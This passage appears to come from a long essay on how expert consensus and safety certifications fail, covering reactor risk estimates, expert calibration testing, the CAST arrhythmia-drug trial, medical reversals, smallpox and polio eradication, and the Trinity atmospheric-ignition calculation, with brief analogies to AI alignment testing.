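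The record is therefore strong evidence against a rate of one in a million for the reactors the world built, and much weaker evidence against 1 in 20,000. It can't confirm a rate as low as 1 in 10 million for a new design, because by the rule of three that would take 30 million reactor-years without a core melt. After Fukushima, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) examined for the NRC whether anyone still needed calculated risks now that there were accidents to count. The calculations and the judgements that go into them remain necessary, because counting accidents can't show an engineer which valve to replace, and there is nothing to count for a new reactor.

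### Testing the experts

Lewis and colleagues did not object to judgement as such, pointing out that the odds on racehorses just before the start are purely opinion but match the results remarkably well over many races. They were more worried about judgements of events nobody had experienced, such as a reactor's pressure vessel bursting. Unlike bettors, who learn within minutes whether they were right, an engineer who gives a reactor vessel one chance in 10 million of bursting this year will probably never find out.

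NUREG-1150, the NRC's successor to WASH-1400, studied five plants using formal expert elicitation. Analysts recruited panels of specialists, trained them to express uncertainty as probabilities, had them study the same evidence, and then questioned them individually and recorded their reasons. They averaged the answers, giving each expert equal weight. In 1989 the NRC also had a committee of American and foreign specialists review the work, which addressed one of Lewis's complaints about WASH-1400. These steps make it easier to see where a number came from, but equal weighting gives experts the same influence regardless of how accurate they usually are.

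In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, proposed remedying this by testing the experts first. Each expert answers questions from their own field, such as how often a certain pump failed last year. The analyst knows the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The test measures calibration, which is how closely the probabilities people state match how often the events occur.

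Suppose two engineers answer ten such questions. One answer falls outside the first engineer's ranges, and five fall outside the second's. A perfectly calibrated expert misses one in ten on average, but luck plays a part, so the useful number is the chance that such an expert would do this badly:

- three or more misses: 7%
- four or more misses: 1.3%
- five or more misses: 0.16%

At a pass mark of 5%, an expert who misses four or more fails. The first engineer passes, but the second fails because only about 1 in 600 well-calibrated experts would miss five or more.

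Cooke's full test also checks where the answers fall within the ranges, since about half should lie above the expert's medians. An expert whose ranges contain all ten answers still fails if every answer is above the median, because a well-calibrated expert would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of that result. Experts could pass by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores how informative the ranges are. The two scores set each expert's weight in the final estimate, and experts with very poor calibration can get a weight of zero.

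Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time still has a 65% chance of passing the simple version, which requires missing no more than three out of ten.

Even so, most experts fail the calibration test. Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies that had used the method since 2006 in *Expert Elicitation* (2018). About seven in ten of the 320 experts scored below 5%, whereas only about one in twenty would if all were well calibrated. The experts were answering questions about their own subjects and knew that somebody would check their answers. In most of the studies, weighting experts by their scores gave better predictions than weighting them equally, on questions not used in the scoring.

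That is a good argument for testing experts before relying on them, but the test can't check the numbers that regulators most want. Ten questions can show whether someone's 90% ranges are too narrow, but not whether their estimate of "1 in 20,000" should have been "1 in 2,000", because there is no set of past core melts to use as questions. Analysts have to assume that experts who judge pumps well will also judge rarer failures well.

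Like engineers making informal guesses, physicists reporting measurements have been overconfident. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff's *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (1986) compared old measurements and recommended values of quantities such as the speed of light with the much more precise values obtained later. The errors were consistently larger than the stated uncertainties allowed for. Physicists can usually estimate random scatter in their data well, but they have to use judgement to allow for flaws in an instrument or method.

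Agreement can make this worse, as it did with the speed of light. In 1929 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,796 kilometres per second, give or take 4, which was right to within the stated error. Several experiments over the next decade gave lower results that agreed well with one another, and in 1941 Birge lowered the recommended value to 299,776, again give or take 4. The true figure is about 299,792, so the new value was off by four times its stated error. Physicists did not correct it until they began using new methods to measure the speed in the late 1940s.

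## Heart-rhythm drugs: agreement built on a stand-in measure

In the 1980s, cardiologists widely agreed that certain drugs would prevent sudden death after a heart attack. The studies behind that belief had counted irregular heartbeats instead of deaths, whereas the physicists who agreed on the wrong speed of light had been measuring the speed itself.

The heartbeat count was a surrogate endpoint, the medical term for a quantity measured in place of the outcome that matters. Researchers use these stand-ins because they are quick and cheap. A portable recorder can show within a day whether a drug has changed a patient's heart rhythm, while a trial that compares death rates may need thousands of patients and several years.

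### Why cardiologists expected the drugs to work

After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start too early in the heart's lower chambers, often without noticing them. DeMets and Friedman, in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, cite studies that linked frequent extra beats to a death rate about four times as high. Two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats better than older drugs did, and patients tolerated them better, so it seemed that the drugs would save lives.

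US regulators had approved both drugs for life-threatening rhythm disorders and for milder ones that caused symptoms. Doctors also gave them to people whose extra beats caused no symptoms. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs by April 1989 (Maloney, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1989).

DeMets and Friedman describe the belief in suppressing extra beats as the consensus of the time, but cardiologists' practice was more divided. In a survey from before the trial's results, only about half of the 252 US cardiologists who replied gave rhythm drugs to patients like those in the trial, and three-quarters of those asked did not reply. Cardiologists may have accepted the theory more widely than they acted on it, so this is not a clear case of nearly all the experts being wrong.

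The direct evidence was already discouraging. Beta blockers, an older class of drugs, did reduce deaths after a heart attack, but they affect the heart in many ways. No trial of any other rhythm drug had shown a significant benefit, and several had not shown even a trend toward one. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists possible explanations. Most of the earlier trials were small and had not selected patients with frequent extra beats, and they may have used the wrong drugs or doses. Each explanation was reasonable, but together they meant that no existing result counted against the theory.

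Doctors convinced by the theory had reason to think a placebo group unethical, because those patients would go without a drug that might save them. Those who gave more weight to the earlier trials could answer that nobody yet knew which group would be better off.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) ran a pilot study of 500 patients. The pilot confirmed that the drugs suppressed extra beats but was too small to compare deaths. In June 1987 the institute began the full trial, planning to recruit 4,400 patients.

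Participants had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. They had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Their hearts also pumped less strongly than normal. According to NHLBI's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, the main chamber could push out no more than 55% of its blood with each beat in patients who enrolled within 90 days of the attack, and no more than 40% in those who enrolled later.

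Before randomising anyone, the investigators tried each patient on one or more of three drugs: encainide, flecainide and moricizine. They kept only patients whose extra beats fell by at least 80%, and excluded anyone whose rhythm got worse or who could not tolerate the drugs. This run-in phase had enrolled 2,309 patients by the end of March 1989, and 1,727 of them (75%) passed. Those who passed then received, at random, either the drug that had worked for them or a matching placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

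Because of the run-in, every patient in the drug group had already responded to the drug as cardiologists wanted. If suppressing extra beats saved lives, it should have done so in these patients.

The investigators originally planned a one-tailed test, which could conclude that a drug lowered the death rate but had no threshold for concluding that the drug raised it. They chose this test partly out of optimism and partly because they believed no monitoring board would let patients keep dying until the evidence of harm met the usual standard of proof. In March 1987 the trial's independent board asked for stronger evidence of benefit and added a boundary for harm, a level of excess deaths that would prompt it to consider stopping the trial.

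In September 1988 the board examined early results for 1,147 patients. To stay objective, its members had chosen not to know which group was taking the drugs. In one group 3 of 576 patients had died suddenly, and in the other 19 of 571. The group with three deaths was taking the placebo, although the theory would have suggested it was taking the drugs. These deaths were only about 5% of the number expected in the trial, so the board decided to wait. Reports that arrived later raised the counts for that date to 10 in the placebo group and 22 in the drug group, which would not have crossed the boundary for harm.

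By April 1989 the difference was too large to put down to luck. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) recorded 33 patients who died of rhythm failure or had a nonfatal cardiac arrest among the 730 on encainide or flecainide, and 9 among the 725 on placebo. If the drugs had made no difference, the chance of at least 33 of those 42 events falling in the drug group would have been about 1 in 7,000. Deaths from all causes numbered 56 in the drug group and 22 in the placebo group. The board recommended stopping both drugs when only about 15% of the expected events had occurred.

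Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, published the final count of deaths and cardiac arrests, which was 63 among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%). NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) describes all 89 patients as having died, but the table that DeMets and Friedman reprint shows that doctors revived eight of them, seven of whom were on the drugs. Without those eight, there were 56 deaths on the drugs and 25 on placebo, so the drugs still more than doubled the death rate.

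The trial continued with moricizine, which had looked slightly better than placebo when the investigators stopped the other two drugs. This time they also randomised patients during the two-week run-in. In those two weeks, 17 patients died suddenly on moricizine and three on placebo, and the board ended the trial in 1991. The original run-in had no placebo group, so if encainide and flecainide had also killed people soon after they started treatment, the comparison of 63 with 26 would not have included those deaths.

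### Which step failed

Cardiologists were right that extra heartbeats predict death and that the drugs suppress those beats, but they wrongly inferred that suppressing the beats would prevent the deaths.

Suppose 12% of patients with frequent extra beats die within a year, against 3% of patients without them. If the beats cause the extra deaths, a drug that removes them should bring the death rate down from 12% towards 3%. But damaged heart muscle may cause both the beats and the extra deaths. In that case, a drug that removes the beats without repairing the damage would leave the death rate at 12%. If the drug also triggers a fatal rhythm in one patient in 20, the death rate would rise to about 16%. Heart recordings would show the same drop in extra beats in all three cases.

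The trial showed that these drugs did more harm than good, but it could not separate the effect of suppressing the beats from the drugs' other effects. Suppression may have been useless, or it may have prevented a few deaths while the other effects caused more. In 1991 the investigators still did not know how the drugs had caused the deaths.

A stand-in measure is a safe guide to a treatment only if it captures the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. A correlation between the stand-in and the outcome in untreated patients can't establish this, because the treatment may change the stand-in without changing the cause of death, or may affect survival in a way the stand-in doesn't reflect. Finding out requires trials that measure both. Scores on AI alignment tests are also stand-in measures, since what matters is how a model behaves in use.

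Counting extra heartbeats also understated the benefit of a treatment that worked. Maloney notes that beta blockers improved survival after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing extra beats. A doctor who chose drugs based on heart recordings could therefore have preferred encainide to a beta blocker.

### Why experience did not correct the belief

Doctors knew that rhythm drugs could make a patient's rhythm worse. *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats* (1985), a survey of cardiologists at 65 university medical centres, found that 98% had seen this happen. But Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, call the trial's result especially surprising because its patients had only a moderate risk of dying from a rhythm failure.

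The harm was also hard to see from one clinic. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), 90% of patients on the drugs were alive after a year, against 95% on placebo. A doctor with 20 such patients on the drugs would have expected two deaths in a year instead of one, when some sudden deaths were likely anyway. Fainting, heart failure and nonfatal rhythm problems were about equally common in both groups, so doctors had no milder warning signs either.

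Some of what doctors saw seemed to confirm the theory. David Rind, a hospital resident in the late 1980s, recalls in Sensible Medicine's *Most Important* that cardiologists tried drugs on patients with dangerous rhythms until they found one that suppressed the problem. Patients who responded to a drug lived much longer than those who responded to none. Rind asked how the cardiologists knew that the procedure was not just picking out people who would have survived anyway. Answering that required giving some responders a placebo, as the trial did. Its placebo group, all responders, had fewer sudden deaths than the planners had expected, which fits Rind's suspicion but does not prove it.

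The number of people the drugs killed outside the trial is disputed. In his book *Deadly Medicine*, Thomas Moore alleged a toll comparable to the losses of a war. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, looked for such a toll in national statistics. They tested for 6,000 to 25,000 extra deaths a year and found no sign of them. Deaths from coronary disease fell steadily, from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 103 in 1990. But total sales of this broad class of rhythm drugs fell slightly while sales of the new ones grew, so the new drugs were largely replacing older ones. If the older drugs were about as dangerous, the switch would not have shown up in the death rate. The statistics are therefore good evidence against a wave of extra deaths when the new drugs arrived, but weak evidence that the whole class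 was safe.

Sales of encainide, flecainide and similar drugs fell by 75% after the trial. Cardiologists may then have become too cautious. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that they extended the warning from heart-attack survivors to people with other kinds of heart disease, whom the trial had not studied.

### How often accepted treatments fail

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 that tested an established medical practice. Of these, 146 (40%) reversed the practice, meaning it proved no better than a lesser treatment or none. Another 138 (38%) reaffirmed it, and the remaining 79 did neither. Few reversals are as harmful as the one in cardiology, since practices that are merely ineffective also count as reversals.

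*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 reversals among 3,017 trials, or 13%. This is far below 40%, partly because the total includes 1,373 trials of new practices, which had no established status to lose. Excluding those trials raises the share to 24%. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021) did the same for cancer journals and found an even lower rate.

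| Journals searched | Studies of established practices | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general journal, 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Three general journals, 2003–2017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| Three cancer journals, 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

Some of these reversals may be wrong. Herrera-Perez and colleagues dropped 19 candidates that systematic reviews contradicted and kept 396. Reviews confirmed 209 of those 396, and the rest had inconclusive reviews or none. Counting only the confirmed reversals would lower the 24% to about 13%.

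Advisory Board's *Mayo Clinic 146 common practices we should reconsider* (2013) reported the first of these results as showing that about 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective. That doesn't follow, because the practices tested are not a random sample. Researchers seldom spend years testing a treatment that nobody doubts, and leading journals may prefer surprising results. Suppose 100 of 1,000 practices are useless, and researchers test 40 of the useless ones and 60 of the 900 that work. Then 40% of the tests end in a reversal, although only 10% of the practices are useless. The tests could also understate the share of useless practices if doctors are so sure of some of them that nobody tests them.

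"Established" is also a looser standard than consensus. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if it appeared in guidelines or if at least some doctors demonstrably used it outside trials. Their figures therefore don't measure how often nearly all the experts in a field are wrong.

They do show that when somebody thought an established practice worth testing and a leading journal published the result, the practice failed between one time in eight and two times in five. Doctors' use of a treatment is therefore weak evidence that it works if nobody has compared the outcomes of patients with and without it. Long use doesn't make up for a missing trial either. Doctors had been using the practices reversed in the cancer journals for a median of at least nine years, and one of them for 50.

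## Smallpox and polio: certifying that a disease is gone

Before the World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox gone in 1980, health workers spent years looking for cases that would have proved the claim wrong. The declaration has held. The WHO was more careful than the cardiologists who prescribed rhythm drugs for years without checking whether their patients lived longer.

In 2015 an international commission certified that one of the three types of wild poliovirus was gone too, and that certification has also remained correct. But health authorities withdrew a vaccine in response, and over the next eight years polio outbreaks paralysed more than 3,300 children.

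### How WHO certified the end of smallpox

Leaders of the campaign describe the procedure in *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter of *Smallpox and Its Eradication*. A WHO scientific group set the criteria in 1967, as an intensified campaign began, and an expert committee confirmed them in 1971. A country with active surveillance could be certified only after at least two years without a known case. The two-year period was arbitrary but left a wide margin. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, health workers found outbreaks after they thought the virus had stopped spreading, but never more than 34 weeks later.

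During the two years, health workers had to keep searching. In the last countries to have smallpox, such as India and Bangladesh, they searched house to house nationwide, and other teams revisited a random sample of places to check their work. In 1978 and 1979, laboratories tested more than 4,000 specimens a year from people with suspicious rashes and found no smallpox.

In western Africa, teams also examined children's faces. Severe smallpox left lasting pockmarks on many survivors, so some older children should have had scars from when the disease was still present. If a team found no scars, it was probably not looking properly. The age of the youngest scarred child indicated when smallpox had last been there. The mild form of the disease seldom left scars, so where it had been common, health workers looked for chickenpox instead, reasoning that a system that could find chickenpox would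 also find smallpox.

Some officials had hidden smallpox cases because they feared punishment for failing to control the disease. Rewards gave their junior staff a reason to report those cases. In 1978 WHO offered $1,000 to the first person to report a confirmed case of person-to-person infection, and nobody collected it.

International commissions then visited to judge whether each country's searches would have found smallpox. The first, which assessed South America in 1973, did this badly. Its chairman was Brazil's own secretary of public health, and it examined the records superficially. It correctly concluded that smallpox was gone, but its checks added little evidence for that conclusion.

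WHO chose later commissions more carefully. For Indonesia, it asked Australia and Malaysia to nominate members, because smallpox could easily have spread to those countries if the commission missed it. Both nominees arrived doubtful, and one thought the disease was almost certainly still present in the slums of Jakarta. Indonesia let the commission go anywhere and question anyone. A commission could accept a country's claim to be free of smallpox or specify what the country still had to do before the commission would accept it.

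By the end of 1979, international commissions had certified 63 countries free of smallpox, and experts had assessed another 16 through visits or detailed reports. The governments of the remaining countries had signed statements reporting no smallpox for at least two years. A global commission certified eradication on 9 December 1979, and the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, declared smallpox eradicated on 8 May 1980.

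### Why two years without a case was strong evidence

Smallpox caused an obvious rash, and the rare infections without one did not spread. The virus had no animal host, and people did not carry it for years without symptoms. It could therefore survive only by passing continuously from one visibly sick person to another.

Suppose smallpox had survived in a single chain of infection, with each patient infecting one other person about three weeks later. That would produce about 35 cases in two years. If health workers had a 10% chance of learning about each case, the chance of missing them all would be 0.9^35, or about 2.5%. With a 20% chance per case, it would be about 0.04%.

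This calculation assumes that the cases are independent. In practice, an official who hid one case would probably hide the next, and a whole chain of cases could go unnoticed in a valley that health workers never visited. Certification therefore needed the rewards and the outside inspections as well as the two-year wait.

The same wait would have been much weaker evidence that yellow fever was gone. Researchers found in the 1930s that the virus also lives in wild animals, so a region could go years without a human case while animals there still carried it.

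Even for smallpox, some of the records were wrong. WHO believed that China had stopped transmission in about 1960, but in 1984 it learned of outbreaks there in the mid-1960s, caused by people who deliberately infected others with smallpox, an old form of inoculation. The error did not undermine the certificate, because the outbreaks happened more than ten years before certification in 1979.

### What the smallpox certificate left out

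The last natural case of smallpox was in Somalia in October 1977. Ten months later, Janet Parker caught the disease, and she died that September. She was a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, where a laboratory was working with the virus.

The global commission treated the Birmingham outbreak like a case brought in by a traveller. Under the 1971 criteria, which predated the outbreak, such cases did not count against eradication if health workers contained them. The accident was also not evidence that smallpox was still spreading anywhere.

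The accident did show that the virus could still kill. The certificate covered natural transmission between people, but not the virus in laboratory freezers. WHO had identified at least 76 laboratories that held it in the mid-1970s, and at least 14 still did in July 1978. The planners had decided not to require the destruction of every stock for certification, because nobody could verify it.

Governments acted on the certificate by ending routine vaccination. This left later generations more vulnerable to a laboratory escape or a deliberate release, but the vaccine itself could not restart the disease because it contained a different virus, vaccinia, which does not turn into smallpox.

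### The certificate for wild polio type 2

Polio is much harder to detect than smallpox. Type 2 poliovirus paralyses only about one in 2,000 of the people it infects, so an outbreak that infects 1,000 people has a 61% chance of paralysing none of them. Two years without a case of paralysis would therefore be weak evidence that the virus was gone.

The Global Commission for the Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication (2015) had far more than two years of evidence. The last case of wild type 2 was in northern India in 1999, and laboratories had since tested nearly 2 million samples without finding it. They had kept finding wild types 1 and 3, as well as type 2 virus that came from vaccines, and these findings, like the old pockmarks, showed that the search worked. On 20 September 2015 the commission certified that "indigenous wild poliovirus type 2 has been eradicated worldwide".

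The certificate covered only wild virus, but the oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened poliovirus. Where too few children are immune, the vaccine virus can spread from child to child and regain its ability to paralyse. The type 2 component caused more than 90% of the cases in such outbreaks, according to *OPV Cessation* by the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), the partnership that runs the campaign. Once wild type 2 was gone, the vaccine was the only remaining cause of type 2 polio, so there was a good case for removing the type 2 component.

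Within two weeks in April 2016, 155 countries and territories switched to an oral vaccine against types 1 and 3 only. The switch required the certificate for wild type 2. It also required that no vaccine-derived type 2 outbreak had persisted for six months or more, but no commission certified this. The global commission had planned to decide only a year or two after the switch whether anyone should formally certify the absence of vaccine-derived virus.

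The commission's certification covered the past and present, but the safety of withdrawing the vaccine depended on how well health workers would respond to future outbreaks. The withdrawal also changed the conditions, because each new group of children would grow up with little or no immunity to stop type 2 from spreading. Any rule that let companies build superintelligence once experts had certified it as safe would have the same problem.

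### The outbreaks after the withdrawal

The first results were encouraging. In the first two years, only four countries had cases of vaccine-derived type 2. Roland Sutter, who worked on polio policy at WHO, reported the early verdict in *Study shows "the switch" was a success, but challenges remain*. Then the outbreaks grew:

| Year after the switch | Cases of paralysis | Countries with cases |
|---|---|---|
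| Third (May 2018 to April 2019) | 84 | 7 |
| Fourth | 544 | 21 |
| Fifth | more than 1,000 | 24 |
| Sixth | 758 | 20 |
| Seventh | 601 | 20 |

Sutter later helped write the formal evaluation, *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024), which concluded that "the switch was a failure". Molodecky and Sutter counted 318 cases between January 2010 and April 2016 and more than 3,300 in the next eight years, a rise from about 50 a year to more than 400. GPEI had spent more than $1.8 billion responding to the outbreaks.

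The withdrawal also prevented some harm, because the oral vaccine occasionally paralyses a child who receives it, or a close contact, without starting an outbreak. GPEI's figures imply that the type 2 component caused at most about 200 such cases a year, so the switch could have prevented up to 1,600 over eight years. At the old rate, outbreaks would have caused about 400 cases in that time, about 2,900 fewer than they did. On this rough count the switch did more harm than good, although nobody knows how many outbreaks there would have been without it.

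GPEI calls the evaluation independent, but GPEI commissioned it and both evaluators had worked on the switch. Sutter had been responsible for the policy at WHO, and Natalia Molodecky had helped estimate immunity to type 2 before the switch. They had little reason to exaggerate the failure, so their overall verdict is more credible. Their explanation of the failure deserves more caution, because they mainly blame the response to outbreaks rather than the decision to withdraw the vaccine.

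### Which assumptions failed

The planners assumed that surveillance would find any outbreak still under way, but Molodecky and Sutter report at least three that had started well before the switch without anyone noticing. One of them, a type 2 outbreak in the Philippines, probably began in March 2014, but laboratories did not detect it until June 2019. That delay of about five years is more than twice the waiting period for smallpox.

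The planners also overestimated immunity. National averages did not show the districts where many children were unprotected. The Democratic Republic of the Congo held two vaccination campaigns just before the switch, after nearly a year without one. Vaccine virus from this period started outbreaks that health workers found about a year later. The country has since had more than 700 cases.

The most damaging assumption was that countries would stop each outbreak quickly. Planners expected three outbreaks in the first year and fewer each year after. They predicted roughly the right number of outbreaks from vaccine given before the switch, but countries failed to stop some of them. Health workers had to fight type 2 outbreaks with a vaccine that contained live type 2 virus, and where they vaccinated too few children, that virus started new outbreaks. Of the 26 vaccine-derived type 2 strains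 detected in the Democratic Republic of the Congo after the switch, 22 came from vaccine used inside the country.

Vaccine supplies also ran short. GPEI had planned a stockpile of 750 million doses of type 2 vaccine for outbreaks but settled for 519 million, and manufacturers had already stopped making more. GPEI had also made introducing inactivated vaccine a condition of the switch. This injected vaccine contains no live virus and protects children from paralysis, though it does less to stop the virus spreading. By April 2016, GPEI had secured only about half the doses it needed, but it went ahead with the switch anyway. By mid-2017, partly to save vaccine, it had halved both the recommended number of vaccination rounds and the number of people each round should target.

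Nobody had defined in advance what would count as failure, or scheduled a review. Molodecky and Sutter think a review after two or three years could have led to corrections before the virus became established in many countries. By then, strict rules for containing type 2 virus also made it hard to reverse the switch and bring back the old vaccine.

### Who had warned of the danger

Modellers had identified most of these risks before 2016. Thompson, Kalkowska and Badizadegan (2023) review their own group's advice in *Looking back at prospective modeling of outbreak response strategies*. A 2012 study listed high immunity, an end to existing outbreaks, an adequate stockpile and an emergency plan among the conditions for success, and named Nigeria, Pakistan and Afghanistan as especially risky. A month before the switch, *Characterization of outbreak response strategies and potential vaccine stockpile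 needs* pointed out that vaccine virus used against one outbreak could spread to other areas.

However, the modellers estimated about a 94% chance of success if countries followed the recommended response to outbreaks. Suppose there was only a 50% chance that countries would do so, and a 10% chance of success if they didn't. The overall chance of success would then have been about 52%, so anyone who remembered only the 94% would have been far too confident.

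The recommended response was four to six vaccination rounds, each reaching 80% of the targeted children. Countries typically held two rounds at first, and Thompson and colleagues estimate that in the worst areas a round reached only 15%. They reran their model from the actual conditions after the switch and found that the recommended response could still have ended transmission. That supports their advice, but they tested it with their own model, and the result doesn't show that the countries with the weakest health services could have carried out the response.

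The modelling groups had also disagreed about extra type 2 vaccination campaigns before the switch. According to *Review of poliovirus modeling performed from 2000 to 2019*, one group at first urged caution, while Thompson's group recommended more campaigns. The cautious group's early model had left out the vaccine virus that routine vaccination was already spreading, but the published version included it.

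The warnings continued after the switch. Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens (2017), in *Lessons From Globally Coordinated Cessation of Serotype 2 Oral Poliovirus Vaccine*, reported that the virus was still circulating in countries that had not stepped up vaccination beforehand. About two years before cases jumped, they warned of uncontrolled outbreaks unless countries used the outbreak vaccine aggressively.

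GPEI accepts that it handled the risks badly but maintains that it based the decision on the best evidence available at the time. That is a reasonable defence of the immunity estimates, whose errors were hard to see in advance, but a weaker one of the timing, because GPEI knew about the vaccine shortages before April 2016.

GPEI reported that cases fell by about 60% between 2020 and 2023 and kept falling in 2024. Its strategy had aimed to stop vaccine-derived type 2 in 2023, according to the Independent Monitoring Board's *Twenty-Third Report* (2024), but it missed that target. GPEI must still eventually withdraw the rest of the oral vaccine, and Molodecky and Sutter estimated in 2024 that meeting the conditions for this would take at least five years. They recommended defining success and failure beforehand, reviewing the results after two years, and considering a withdrawal that starts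 in the lowest-risk regions.

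## Atmospheric ignition and particle colliders: safety arguments that could not be tried out

Health officials could have corrected the polio vaccine withdrawal after the first outbreaks. But the physicists who tested the first atomic bomb would have had no second chance if it had ignited the atmosphere, as some of them had once feared. They and the physicists who later ran particle colliders had to rely on calculation. AI researchers disagree about whether alignment will allow repeated attempts.

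### The nitrogen calculation

In 1942, about eight physicists were discussing bomb designs in Berkeley when one of them, Edward Teller, pointed out that nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. An atomic bomb might heat the surrounding air enough to start fusion, which might then spread until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, the future head of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, took a train to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men concluded that further experiments were needed to confirm that the air would not ignite.

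Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, estimated how often two nitrogen nuclei would get close enough to fuse. In an interview in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled finding ignition "just incredibly unlikely" and said that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. But nobody had measured the reaction by July 1945, when Los Alamos exploded the first bomb in the Trinity test. Bethe told Horgan that the danger had not crossed his mind that day. He had worried that the initiator, which he had helped design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle.

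Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret report, LA-602, in August 1946. A fire spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses it, so they compared the two rates for burning nitrogen:

- Gain: when two nitrogen nuclei fuse, the fragments fly apart with up to 17.7 million electronvolts of energy, and their collisions heat the nuclei around them.
- Loss: some of this energy passes to electrons, which give off X-rays as nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes.

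Without measurements of how readily nitrogen fuses, they assumed the worst. In one version of the calculation, any two nuclei that touched would fuse, and all the energy released would stay in the burning air. Even so, energy losses exceeded energy gains at every temperature.

The margin narrowed as the air got hotter. Near 100 billion degrees, the energy losses were less than three times the gains. But a fission bomb would have to burn more than 1,000 tonnes of material to heat a large enough ball of air to that temperature. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a fireball that large, the electrons would also lose extra energy by colliding with escaping light.

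The report ended less confidently. It could not rule out some more complicated way for the air to keep burning, and it called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Physicists could not safely test atmospheric ignition, but they could measure the missing reaction rates, which were the most uncertain numbers in the argument. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to do this in the early 1950s, without telling the experimenters why the rates were needed. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than Teller's group had assumed.

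Those measurements are much better evidence than the safe outcome of the Trinity test. A test with a 10% chance of igniting the atmosphere would still have ended safely nine times in ten.

The only well-known figure for the risk has no known basis. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that LA-602 contains no probability and no results from which to derive one. Bethe suggested that Compton, a leader of the project, had made the number up. He said elsewhere that Buck had misunderstood Compton, and told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. But as far as Kent knows, Compton never publicly corrected the interview, and Kent infers that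 he probably did consider such a risk roughly acceptable. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, Los Alamos detonated a new kind of hydrogen bomb at Bikini, in the Marshall Islands. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the laboratory's scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles (18,000 square kilometres) and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

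The usual explanation is that the designers neglected reactions of lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the fuel. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses this as an example of experts who understood the theory but left something out of their model.

Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, show that the explanation is false. Calculations with modern computer codes at Los Alamos, where they work, showed that lithium-7 had added little to the yield, and an independent check they requested from the Livermore weapons laboratory gave similar results. The explanation was plausible because physicists had badly underestimated how readily lithium-7 produces tritium, a fusion fuel. Their figure rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. Bates and Chadwick speculate that the real error lay elsewhere,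 perhaps in the equations for how the bomb's materials behave under extreme conditions, but they doubt that anyone will ever fully understand it.

The experts therefore got the yield wrong, and many of them then accepted a wrong explanation for the error. The lithium-7 story appeared in internal Los Alamos documents as well as popular histories. People close to the weapons programme repeated it for decades, although they could eventually have checked it by calculation.

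Bravo is a reason to distrust confident predictions in nuclear physics, but it is less of a reason to distrust LA-602. The bomb's designers were making a best estimate, which could be wrong in either direction. Konopinski and colleagues needed only to show that energy losses exceeded gains, and they could assume the more dangerous case wherever they were unsure. An error of a factor of two would have mattered only at temperatures that no planned bomb could produce in a large enough volume of air.

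### Three ways a collider might destroy the Earth

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed the idea that RHIC could make black holes and called another disaster, involving particles named strangelets, "not plausible". The press nevertheless took up the question of safety. Wilczek and three colleagues then reviewed three possible disasters:

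- Black holes: a collision might create a tiny black hole that swallows the surrounding matter and eventually the Earth.
- Vacuum decay: empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state. A violent collision might tip a small region into a lower state, and the change would then spread through the universe at the speed of light.
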